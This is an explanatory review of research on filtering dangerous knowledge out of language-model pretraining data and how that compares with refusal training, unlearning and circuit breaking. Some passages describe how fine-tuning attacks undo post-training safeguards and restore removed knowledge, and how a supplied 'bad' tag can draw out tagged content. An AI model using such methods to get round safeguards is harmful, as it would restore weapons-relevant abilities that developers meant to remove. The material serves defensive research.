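These methods flag different text, so a developer who picks a ready-made filter is also choosing what counts as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several existing filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people. One word list mostly matched pornographic terms, while another mostly matched racist and misogynistic ones. A fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences. A program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, but these included only 36% of the sentences fastText had flagged.

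Filters for general quality are a poor substitute for harm filters. In the same study, one quality filter removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so harmful sentences made up a larger share of the remaining text.

All these methods also share a limitation that Rathi and Radford describe. The methods detect text *about* a subject, but the developer wants to remove text that *teaches* the ability. These are mostly the same text, but an influential passage may not appear to be about the subject.

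### Precision, recall and rare text

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of the other two. A filter with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 0.18.

Precision also depends on how rare the unwanted text is. In the following invented example, a corpus of 10 million documents contains 20,000 harmful documents (0.2%) and 9.98 million harmless ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags.

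| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful documents caught | 19,000 | 16,000 |
| Harmful documents missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 99,800 | 9,980 |
| Precision | 16% | 62% |
| F1 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| F1 if half the documents were harmful | 0.97 | 0.89 |

At the lower threshold, the filter wrongly flags only 1% of harmless documents, yet five out of six documents it flags are harmless, because 1% of the harmless documents far outnumber the harmful ones. This may still be acceptable, because the filter removes only 1.2% of the corpus.

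The last row shows why test scores can mislead. For the same classifier, the lower threshold has the better F1 on a test set that is half harmful, but the higher threshold has the better F1 on the actual corpus. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of unwanted text than the web does, because otherwise people would have to label thousands of pages to find a few examples. At most about a third of Mendu and colleagues' 491 pages were toxic, compared with 2% to 4% of the pages in the web corpora they examined, so their precision of 87% cannot be applied to the web.

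### Cascades

A cascade saves compute by running a quick test on all the text and a good classifier only on what the test flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer quickly rejected most candidates. For pretraining data, the first stage can be a blocklist and the second a small language model, as in one of O'Brien and colleagues' filters.

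In the invented example, suppose a second classifier reviews everything the first flagged at the lower threshold. If it recognises 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 17,100 harmful documents and removes 4,990 harmless ones. Precision rises from 16% to 77%, and the second classifier processes only 118,800 of the 10 million documents.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated searches for security flaws, warns that two copies of one model with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. In the extreme case, the second stage repeats every mistake of the first and uses more compute without improving the results. The paper recommends a second stage that differs in some important way, for example by using another company's model or another kind of evidence.

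A cascade also cannot catch anything its first stage misses, because only flagged items reach the next stage. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this on 2,364 web pages, using images of the pages to detect overlays such as pop-ups. When the first stage sent 99% of the pages to the better model, it missed no overlays, but the better model still had to run on nearly every page. When it sent 47%, it missed 31% of the overlays. The paper recommends running the better model on every page when misses have serious consequences. The same reasoning favours a first stage with very high recall in a safety filter, even if its precision is poor.

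Developers can also run two filters in parallel and flag a document if either filter flags it. This raises recall, but it also flags every document that either filter flags by mistake.

### Anthropic's comparison of filters

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used most of these methods in their August 2025 study, which aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built five kinds of detector:

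- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, prompted with a written definition (in two versions)
- a comparison of two models' losses, with the specialised model either fine-tuned on harmful documents or shown some in its prompt
- a fastText classifier
- a list of names, which scored a document by how densely they appeared in it

The study had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so it used generated ones. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The harmful ones were answers to questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, written by a version of the same model that had not learned to refuse. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned small model at 0.94. The study did not test the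 list of names this way because the list covered only some of the harms.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model scanned it instead. Chen and colleagues also combined the small model with the prompted model in a two-step filter, and with the list of names in a parallel filter. They then pretrained models on the data from each filter.

The order of the results changed. The list of names brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the small model already caught the documents that contained them. The two-step filter, which included the classifier with the highest F1, slightly raised the models' WMDP scores instead of lowering them. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that the generated documents were unlike real ones, seems likely. Every test document was a model's answer to an exam question, whereas a corpus contains papers, forum threads and adverts.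 Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged text that it or a closely related model had written, which may have made the task easier. A lead of 0.02 on such a test was weak evidence about which filter would work better on the web.

### The threshold curve and the result

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison at several thresholds. Lowering the threshold removes more text, and each setting gives one point on a curve, with the remaining harmful knowledge on one axis and a useful ability on the other. They expressed multiple-choice results relative to the unfiltered model:

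relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

A score of 1 means filtering did not change performance, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing. A good filter gives a low score on WMDP and a score near 1 on everything else. Scores on harmless chemistry and biology fell most when a filter was too aggressive, so the team used those subjects to compare the filters.

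The small model's filter, at a threshold of 0.939, lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (both ±0.4 points). This gives a relative score of 0.67, which is the reported 33% reduction. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, MMLU, or chemistry and biology. Mathematics results were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others, but showed no significant drop at this one.

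Filtering lowered the model's score by 2.9 points, which is about a third of its advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered its score by much more than that.

The 33% reduction is relative to a low starting point. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, its 33.7% accuracy without the filter means that it knew about 12 answers in every 100, and its 30.8% accuracy with it means about 8. It is unclear whether the same filter would remove a third of a much more knowledgeable model's advantage over guessing. The 33% figure is also imprecise. If the margins of 0.4 points are standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 22% and 44%.

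Both figures are calculated as if all accuracy above 25% came from knowledge, but some of it may come from the shortcuts in WMDP's questions. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 73% on the biology questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and 43% on the rest. Chen and colleagues also chose their filter and threshold after seeing WMDP results, which may have made the final figure slightly too favourable.

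### Choosing a threshold

F1 is a common guide for choosing a threshold. Rathi and Radford, for example, used the threshold with the highest F1 for their main results. But F1 gives missed documents and false alarms equal weight, even though they aren't equally bad when filtering out weapons knowledge.

A developer who can estimate how much harm each kind of error does can add up the harm at each threshold. In the invented example, moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 3,000 more harmful documents and flags 89,820 more harmless ones. The lower threshold is therefore better if missing a harmful document does more than 30 times as much harm as losing a harmless one. That is easy to believe for a manual on making a pathogen more transmissible, but not for a rude forum post.

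The same reasoning gives a rule for single documents. A filter should flag a document when its probability of being harmful is above:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If keeping a harmful document is 30 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the filter should remove any document with more than about a 3% chance of being harmful. This includes documents that are probably harmless, because the few harmful ones among them matter much more.

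But a classifier's score is often not a true probability. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents and gives correct probabilities for that mixture. In a corpus where only one document in 500 is harmful, a score of 0.94 would correspond to a probability of about 3%. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 may therefore be less demanding than it looks. With a different classifier, O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of their mid-training documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%. Thresholds like these are hard to interpret without checking samples of the documents on either side.

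How much harm a filter's errors do also depends on the rest of the training plan. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the best threshold for a quality filter varies with the computing budget, and that looser filters work better when the budget is large. False alarms thus do more harm to a developer with plenty of computing power. However, Rathi and Radford found that larger models could keep most of their other abilities under aggressive filtering by learning them from the remaining text, though the filtering still lowered performance somewhat across the board.

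The harm from wrongly flagging a document also depends on what developers do with flagged text. Deleting a harmless document only loses what it would have taught the model. *DETER* (2026) trains the model to become worse at predicting text from the unwanted subject, so a false alarm can push the model away from something it should learn. The paper did not vary the quality of its classifier, and how much damage such mistakes do is still unknown.

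## Deleting, masking, down-weighting, tagging or rewriting flagged text

Once a classifier has flagged a document, the developer can delete it, remove only the unwanted words, show it to the model less often, tag it as bad, rewrite it or replace it with something harmless. The developer can also let the model learn from the text but confine that learning to a part of the network that can be removed later. The options differ mainly in how much harmless text they lose and how much less effective they become when the classifier misses unwanted text.

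### Deleting and replacing documents

Deletion is the simplest option. It needs no change to the training software, and anyone with access to the corpus can check what is left. O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. both deleted whole documents.

Deleting whole documents is imprecise because documents mix subjects. When Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from a web corpus, their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least some medical tokens. Deleting the flagged documents therefore removed much non-medical text and still left medical passages in the rest.

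Deletion also leaves a gap in the training budget. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) points out that strictly filtered web datasets keep only a few trillion tokens, which may not be enough to train the best models without several passes over the same text. Safety filters usually remove much less than quality filters do, so choosing replacement text is the more pressing problem for them. Adding general web text would reduce the whole subject area's share of the training data. Harmless text on a nearby subject, such as the biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used in one of their mixtures, helps preserve the surrounding knowledge but may also teach some of what the filter was meant to remove. Developers can make similar replacements in fine-tuning data, one example at a time.

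### Deleting or masking single tokens

Some unwanted content, such as a phone number, is easy to cut from a web page without making the page less useful. Reflection filtered out sexual content and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all of Beam's pretraining data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Knowledge is harder to cut because it has no fixed format and can be spread across a whole paragraph.

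Rathi and Radford tested whether this could work for knowledge, with medicine as the domain to be forgotten. They counted clinical information, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology as medical, but not public health, psychiatry or biochemistry without a medical use. They first had to label single tokens, which is much harder than labelling documents. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Language models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, about 600 of which passed a quality check.

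Rathi and Radford labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded unusually strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that all of "insert the catheter" would be labelled and not just "catheter". Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a 224-million-parameter classifier, which reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text.

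They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered text, on text without the flagged documents, and on text with the medical tokens either masked or removed (replaced with a placeholder). Masking leaves the tokens in the text, so sentences stay coherent, but the model may still learn something about them because it uses them to predict what follows. Removal prevents this but breaks sentences.

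Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters at many thresholds, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did.

They expressed the overall effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

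A slowdown of 30 means that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered model with a thirtieth of the compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was around 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. It grew with model size for both methods, because unfiltered models improved faster at medicine than filtered models as they got bigger.

The figure of 7,000 is less reliable than the figure of 30. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest training run used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown is outside that range and seems to depend on extending the trend to unfiltered models smaller than any in the series. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that measuring loss on medical text favours a method that stops the model from practising exactly those tokens, so they gave their largest models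 exams too.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. Token filtering also reduced correct answers to open questions about health, by a factor of ten according to one part of the paper and up to twenty according to another. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained without the flagged documents still linked botulism to food.

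When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, the first few errors did the most damage. A very low threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough to tolerate the lost text. Labelling individual tokens may not be necessary. In another test, each token inherited the label of its sentence or document, and classifiers trained on these labels made only slightly worse filters, although the difference grew with model size. These coarser labels are useful for subjects such as weapons, where a sparse autoencoder may lack suitable features.

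The filter was also about ten times less effective when applied only after 40% of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) similarly found benefits from starting early, either at the beginning or after 20% of pretraining, though it studied adding safety-related data rather than removing knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that, because most of the effect comes early, a developer could pretrain a filtered model for the public and then train the missing material back into a copy for trusted users, without starting again. They expect that training the material back in would still be quite expensive for an attacker.

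### Relearning and refusing after token filtering

Rathi and Radford tested how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They did the same to unfiltered models that had gone through RMU, a common unlearning method. RMU trains a finished model so that its internal response to text from the domain to be forgotten becomes random, while its response to other text stays the same.

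| Safeguard on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Before the attack, RMU looked like the strongest safeguard, with a loss on medical text about three times as high as after token removal. Most of this apparent protection disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, so a bad score on the forget domain is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. As models grew, the fine-tuning needed to undo each method fell relative to pretraining, most steeply for RMU. Document filtering withstood only one and a half times as much fine-tuning as RMU here, so token removal's 13-fold advantage over RMU does not carry over to filters that delete whole documents.

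A developer would probably want a filtered model to refuse health questions rather than give confident wrong answers. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, even though it had not been taught the subject, and showed no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Masking led to slightly fewer refusals of health questions than no filtering. Document filtering did worst, because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

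They suggest this happens because a model can tell words it has trained on from words it has not. That would let it recognise medicine as a whole but not distinguish between branches of medicine. In a separate test, the filtered models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss strokes but refuse questions about pathogens could not rely on this effect.

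### Sampling flagged text less often

Down-weighting keeps all the documents but changes how often each kind appears. Suppose category k contains n tokens and has a sampling weight w. Its share of training is:

share of k = wₖnₖ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼnⱼ

In a training run of T tokens, the model makes share × T ÷ nₖ passes over a category, where share is the fraction of training tokens drawn from that category and nₖ is the number of tokens the category has in the corpus. In this invented example, the corpus has 800 billion tokens of general text, 150 billion of ordinary biology and 50 billion of flagged biology, and the training budget is 1,000 billion tokens.

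| Weights | General text | Ordinary biology | Flagged biology | Passes over flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 800 billion | 150 billion | 50 billion | 1.00 |
| Flagged 0.2 | 833 billion | 156 billion | 10 billion | 0.21 |
| Flagged 0.2, ordinary biology 1.27 | 800 billion | 190 billion | 10 billion | 0.20 |
| Flagged 0 | 842 billion | 158 billion | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a weight of 0.2 gives the 50 billion tokens of flagged text a weighted size of 10 billion, out of a weighted total of 960 billion. Flagged text therefore makes up 1.04% of training, or about 10.4 billion tokens. The third row raises the weight of ordinary biology so that biology as a whole still makes up a fifth of the training data.

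At 0.21 passes over the flagged text, about four in five flagged documents never appear in training. A fact that occurs in only one document would probably be missing. But if 50 papers describe the same laboratory method, training will still include about ten of them. Down-weighting therefore works better on rare details than on knowledge that many documents repeat.

The open project Marin shows how developers choose such weights. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team combined 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates across the datasets cut 2.13 trillion tokens, and removing documents that overlapped with benchmark questions or answers cut another 13.66 billion. Software then sorted the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands.

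Two hundred weights are too many to guess well, and testing them on a full-size model would take far too much compute. The team trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture, and recorded their benchmark scores. It then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the scores from the weights, and used it to help choose the weights for the large model.

These weights reflect quality, because the regression predicts benchmark performance. A bucket gets a high weight if its text raises the scores, whether or not the text is dangerous. Adapting the method for safety would require a bucket for hazardous text and a measure of harm among the scores. Dangerous knowledge is difficult to measure this way, because small models may learn too little of it for any test to detect a difference. Rathi and Radford chose medicine for that reason.

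*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* notes that practical schedules mostly adjust the weights of whole data sources, because finer control takes too much computation. *Organize the Web* (2025) tuned the mix of topics and formats for benchmark performance and found that a popular quality filter, FineWeb-Edu, works largely by changing this mix. Reproducing only the filter's mix kept up to 84% of its benefit. A filter can therefore down-weight a topic without anyone intending it. Developers also use weights deliberately to repair a dataset that filtering has skewed.

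Direct comparisons of down-weighting and deletion for safety are scarce. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made one as part of a larger study. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and used a classifier to score the toxicity of each sentence. One model trained on a corpus without the most toxic documents. Another trained on everything, with each sentence's loss multiplied by:

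weight = exp(−toxicity ÷ β)

The constant β controls how sharply the weight falls. If β were 0.5, a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.9 would count about 17% as much as a harmless one. This down-weighting reduced toxic output only slightly and noticeably lowered general ability, while deletion was among the best methods at reducing toxic output. The result is evidence against this formula, but a test on one small model size can't show whether sampling weights would work in a modern corpus.

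A filter that misses a random half of the unwanted documents amounts to sampling them all at half the usual rate, so imperfect filters provide indirect evidence about down-weighting. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 800 million parameters using a filter that had labels for only half the data. Halving exposure had very little effect, since the filtered models predicted text on the subjects meant to be removed as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

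For fine-tuning, *Antibody* (2026) reduces the weight of an example when a safety-trained model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to the harmful answer in the data. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this kept the model from fitting the harmful examples. However, those examples still have some influence, and as it weakens the model's safety training, their weight increases. The method needs an extra training stage before fine-tuning to counter this.

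Down-weighting makes more sense when the model should have some exposure to the text, for instance so that it can recognise abuse. When the model should not learn what the text contains at all, a weight of zero is much better than a small one.

### Tagging and rewriting

Conditional training did best in the study by Korbak and colleagues. Software scores each sentence and puts a "good" or "bad" marker before it based on the score. The model then trains on all the text, with the toxic sentences kept at full weight, and learns what each kind of text looks like and which marker goes with it. When people use the model, the software starts it off with the "good" marker.

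Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model's performance on other tasks stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Korbak and colleagues repeated the experiment with personal information and badly formatted Python code, and conditional training offered one of the best trade-offs between behaviour and ability in all three cases. Deletion usually came close to it on behaviour and beat it on code formatting, but for personal information and code, deletion lowered general ability more than any other method.

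Tagging from the start of pretraining helped here too. For personal information, the score for unwanted output was 0.0013 when the tags were present throughout and 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half. None of the models was secure, though. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, its prompts were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

Korbak and colleagues also went below a weight of zero by training the model to make the words in toxic sentences less probable. This protected best against hostile prompts meant to elicit toxic text, but the model became very bad at predicting the last word of ordinary passages.

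The main argument for tags is that the model can learn from bad text without imitating it by default. This is also why tags are unsuitable for dangerous knowledge. A model that has learned a virus protocol under a "bad" marker retains the protocol, and anyone who controls the model's input can supply that marker.

Rewriting has the same limitation, because a protocol for growing a virus is still usable when it is politely worded. Rewriting helps when the problem is tone or framing. For example, a model can turn an abusive post about vaccines into a calm explanation of the same facts. This keeps useful information that deletion would lose, but it requires a model to write new text, which may introduce errors. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al.) combined rewriting with tags.

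### Confining knowledge to a removable part

With all the methods so far, the model learns as usual from any flawed text the classifier misses. Conditional training even marks that text as "good". *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to reduce this problem. The method blocks part of the gradient, the calculation that determines how training adjusts each parameter, so that flagged text changes only a reserved set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

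Training a model to store what it learns from flagged text in a reserved part of the network has an advantage over deleting the text, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They trained a language model so that whatever it learned from predicting the word "California" went into one reserved position in its internal state. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that position also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had routed only "California" there. Once the reserved part has become useful for a subject, the model tends to use it for related text too. Unflagged text on the subject then produces smaller errors elsewhere in the network, so the other parameters tend to learn less from it.

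A test with children's stories aimed to make a model forget every story that mentioned forests or trees. When all of those stories were labelled, deletion held up best against retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing made the model forget more than deletion did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. In a larger test on virology, with a 700-million-parameter model, removing the part of the model reserved for virology damaged its predictions of general web text even more than its predictions of biology text, and the model needed further training to recover. After that training and a short attempt to retrain it on biology, its loss was 0.18 higher than before on biology but only 0.03 higher on general text.

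Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage. It treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text flagged as unwanted changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text that is clearly harmless passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Text without a confident label trains the whole network normally.

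One experiment measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining parameters learned as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from fewer than one million. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million as usual. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining parameters in larger models, although the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

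In a second test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter that deleted only biology articles and a strict one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. The strict filter removed more biology knowledge than the weak one, which suggests that the neighbouring articles taught some biology. Replacing filtered text with text on nearby subjects could therefore restore some of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. Gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one.

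However, the model learned general knowledge more slowly, as if it had lost about 5% of its training compute. The removal of biology knowledge was also barely more durable than with filtering. Fine-tuning restored the lost biology knowledge after 92 million tokens, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for RMU.

Removable parts also let developers offer different versions of one model. The models of Roland and colleagues have a shared core and separate small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always trains that subject's module and only sometimes the core. A hospital could use the model with the virology module switched on, while the public version has all four switched off. The four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering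 would need a separate run for each.

In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the models performed about as well as filtered ones when the labels were complete. With half the labels missing, they did as well on the forgotten subjects as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training, while filtered models matched one 85% of the way through. The attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would weaken the separation. They also expect that some developers will not want the added complexity.

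All these methods require pretraining from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to already trained models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. They copy the experts whose usage differs most between hazardous and general text, then continue training, updating only the copies on hazardous text and only the originals on general text. Finally, they delete the copies and apply RMU lightly to remove remaining hazardous knowledge. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%.

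After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the best unlearning method. But the two models were not fine-tuned in the same state, because Jin and colleagues reattached the hazardous experts to theirs before fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, so that the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so the 42.8% does not measure how that model would respond to an attack.

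Filtering has one clear advantage over all of these methods because it never creates the dangerous version of the model. A developer who trains a model with removable parts has the complete model at some point in training, and has to either destroy it or keep it from being stolen.

### Filtering again with the filtered model

A developer can also repeat the process. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Robin Young of the University of Cambridge proposes training a model on a filtered corpus, having it judge that corpus by a written set of rules, deleting what it rejects and training a new model on the rest. The cycle continues until a model accepts everything it trained on. No experiment has yet tested the proposal. Young mentions that Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3, but that was a single step between two generations, not a deliberate series.

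The process must stop eventually, because each round can only remove documents from a finite corpus, but how quickly it stops is less certain. If every round removes a share p of the remaining harmful text, (1 − p)ⁿ of the original amount is left after n rounds, so three rounds with p = 0.5 would leave 12.5%. Young expects later rounds to find less, and gives the example of a first round that removes 80% of the harmful text and a second that removes half of the rest, for a total of 90%.

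Even that requires each new model to catch harmful text the last one missed. If both miss the same text, the second round removes only harmless text or nothing at all. Young hopes that cleaner training data will make harmful text easier for a model to spot, because it would be unusual, but concedes that a model may need to have seen such text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford's findings on this are mixed. Their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but struggled with distinctions within medicine, which are the kind of distinction a filter for dangerous virology would have to make.

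Young also offers a formula meant to limit how much useful text the process can lose, but it leaves out useful text wrongly flagged as harmful. For example, it does not account for the fact that deleting the entire corpus would remove all the useful text along with the harmful text. Another unsolved problem is that repeated filtering may leave documents that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

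As a gentler alternative, Young suggests having the model compare pairs of documents and multiplying each document's sampling weight by the share of comparisons it wins. A borderline document would then become rarer instead of disappearing. But over many rounds, this approaches deletion. If one document wins 25% of its comparisons and another wins 75%, the first has a third of the second's weight after one round. If the win rates stay the same, it has 1/243 of the second's weight after five rounds.

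Each round also requires pretraining another model. Young thinks five to ten rounds with a medium-sized model would be enough for a first experiment, which a laboratory that already pretrains models could afford. For the largest models, a developer would more likely use each generation to filter the training data for the next, as Meta reportedly did.

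## Removing dangerous knowledge, compared with post-training safeguards

Filtering is an alternative to methods that change the model after pretraining. Developers can revise these methods without pretraining again, and the best of them work about as well as filtering if nobody tampers with the model. This similarity no longer holds once someone can train the model further, which anyone can do if its weights are public.

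### Refusal training, unlearning and circuit breaking

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Reflection recently used it on Beam. The company gave a model its safety policy and a request, and had the model write several answers with reasoning for each. A judge model threw out answers that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one, and another model rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers to avoid reciting the policy. Reflection then trained a copy of Beam on these answers without the policy in the prompt, so the copy had to work out what to refuse. Reflection also used reinforcement learning to reward the copy for correctly choosing whether to refuse, then merged the copy's behaviour into the released model.

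In Reflection's own tests, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. Improving one figure tends to worsen the other. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms while answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%, and the final merging step reversed much of both changes.

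Refusal training changes what a model is willing to say, whereas unlearning is meant to change what it knows. RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford compared with their filters, makes a model's internal response to text on the unwanted subject random. Circuit breaking is a close relative that specifies more exactly how the internal response should change. It works on activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text, and minimises a loss of roughly this form:

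loss = a × (change in activations on harmless text) + b × max(0, cosine of the angle between old and new activations on harmful text)

The constants a and b set the balance between the two goals. The first term keeps the model's processing of harmless text unchanged. The second is largest when activations on harmful text point in their original direction (a cosine of 1) and falls to zero when they are at right angles to it (a cosine of 0). When they are at right angles, later layers no longer receive the information they used, which scrambles the answer. The training adjusts only small matrices added to a few of the model's layers.

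O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking as the main method to compare with their filter because an earlier comparison had found it the most resistant to tampering. They also tested it together with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withhold an unwanted answer even when an algorithm alters its activations to provoke that answer.

### Why further training undoes them

O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities a model already has. Further fine-tuning on a related task can remove the wrapper and restore the old ability after only a few examples. In earlier tests, attackers could consistently undo post-training safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, often fewer. A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it processes a small batch of text.

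Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training. A few examples can teach a model that still has the knowledge to stop refusing, but a model that never saw the removed papers has to learn their contents fact by fact.

Companies that keep a model's weights private can decide who fine-tunes it and on what, and can run separate classifiers that screen requests and answers. Maiwald and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can leave such classifiers out. Any protection such a model has must therefore be in its weights.

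### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained a set of models to test this. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. The team stopped there because the unfiltered model had reached 50% on the standard biology questions from WMDP, which showed that it had enough dangerous knowledge to measure. They spent the rest of their computing budget on filters.

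The team ran the blocklist on more than 400 million documents. The strict filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The two-stage filter deleted only the flagged documents that the classifier also labelled dangerous. The team also combined the two filters, using the blocklist alone for pretraining and both stages for mid-training, which removed 4.96% of the mid-training documents.

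Using both stages throughout added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. About half of that went on generating synthetic examples to train the classifier. The blocklist needed no GPUs, and running the classifier over the flagged text took about a quarter of a percent of the training computation, so a developer who reused the classifier for its next model would add less than 0.83%.

The table gives the results for all combinations. The first test gives the model a question with four options. The second never shows it the options together, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both.

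| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options separate | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
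| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

In a summary for general readers, O'Brien and colleagues write that their best filters brought the models to near-random performance. This is accurate for the second test. On the first, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the best filtered model still scored 9 points above it, so the filter removed about half of the measured advantage. The rest may come from knowledge in documents the filter missed, or from skill at guessing which of four options looks right. The team suspected that guessing played a part.

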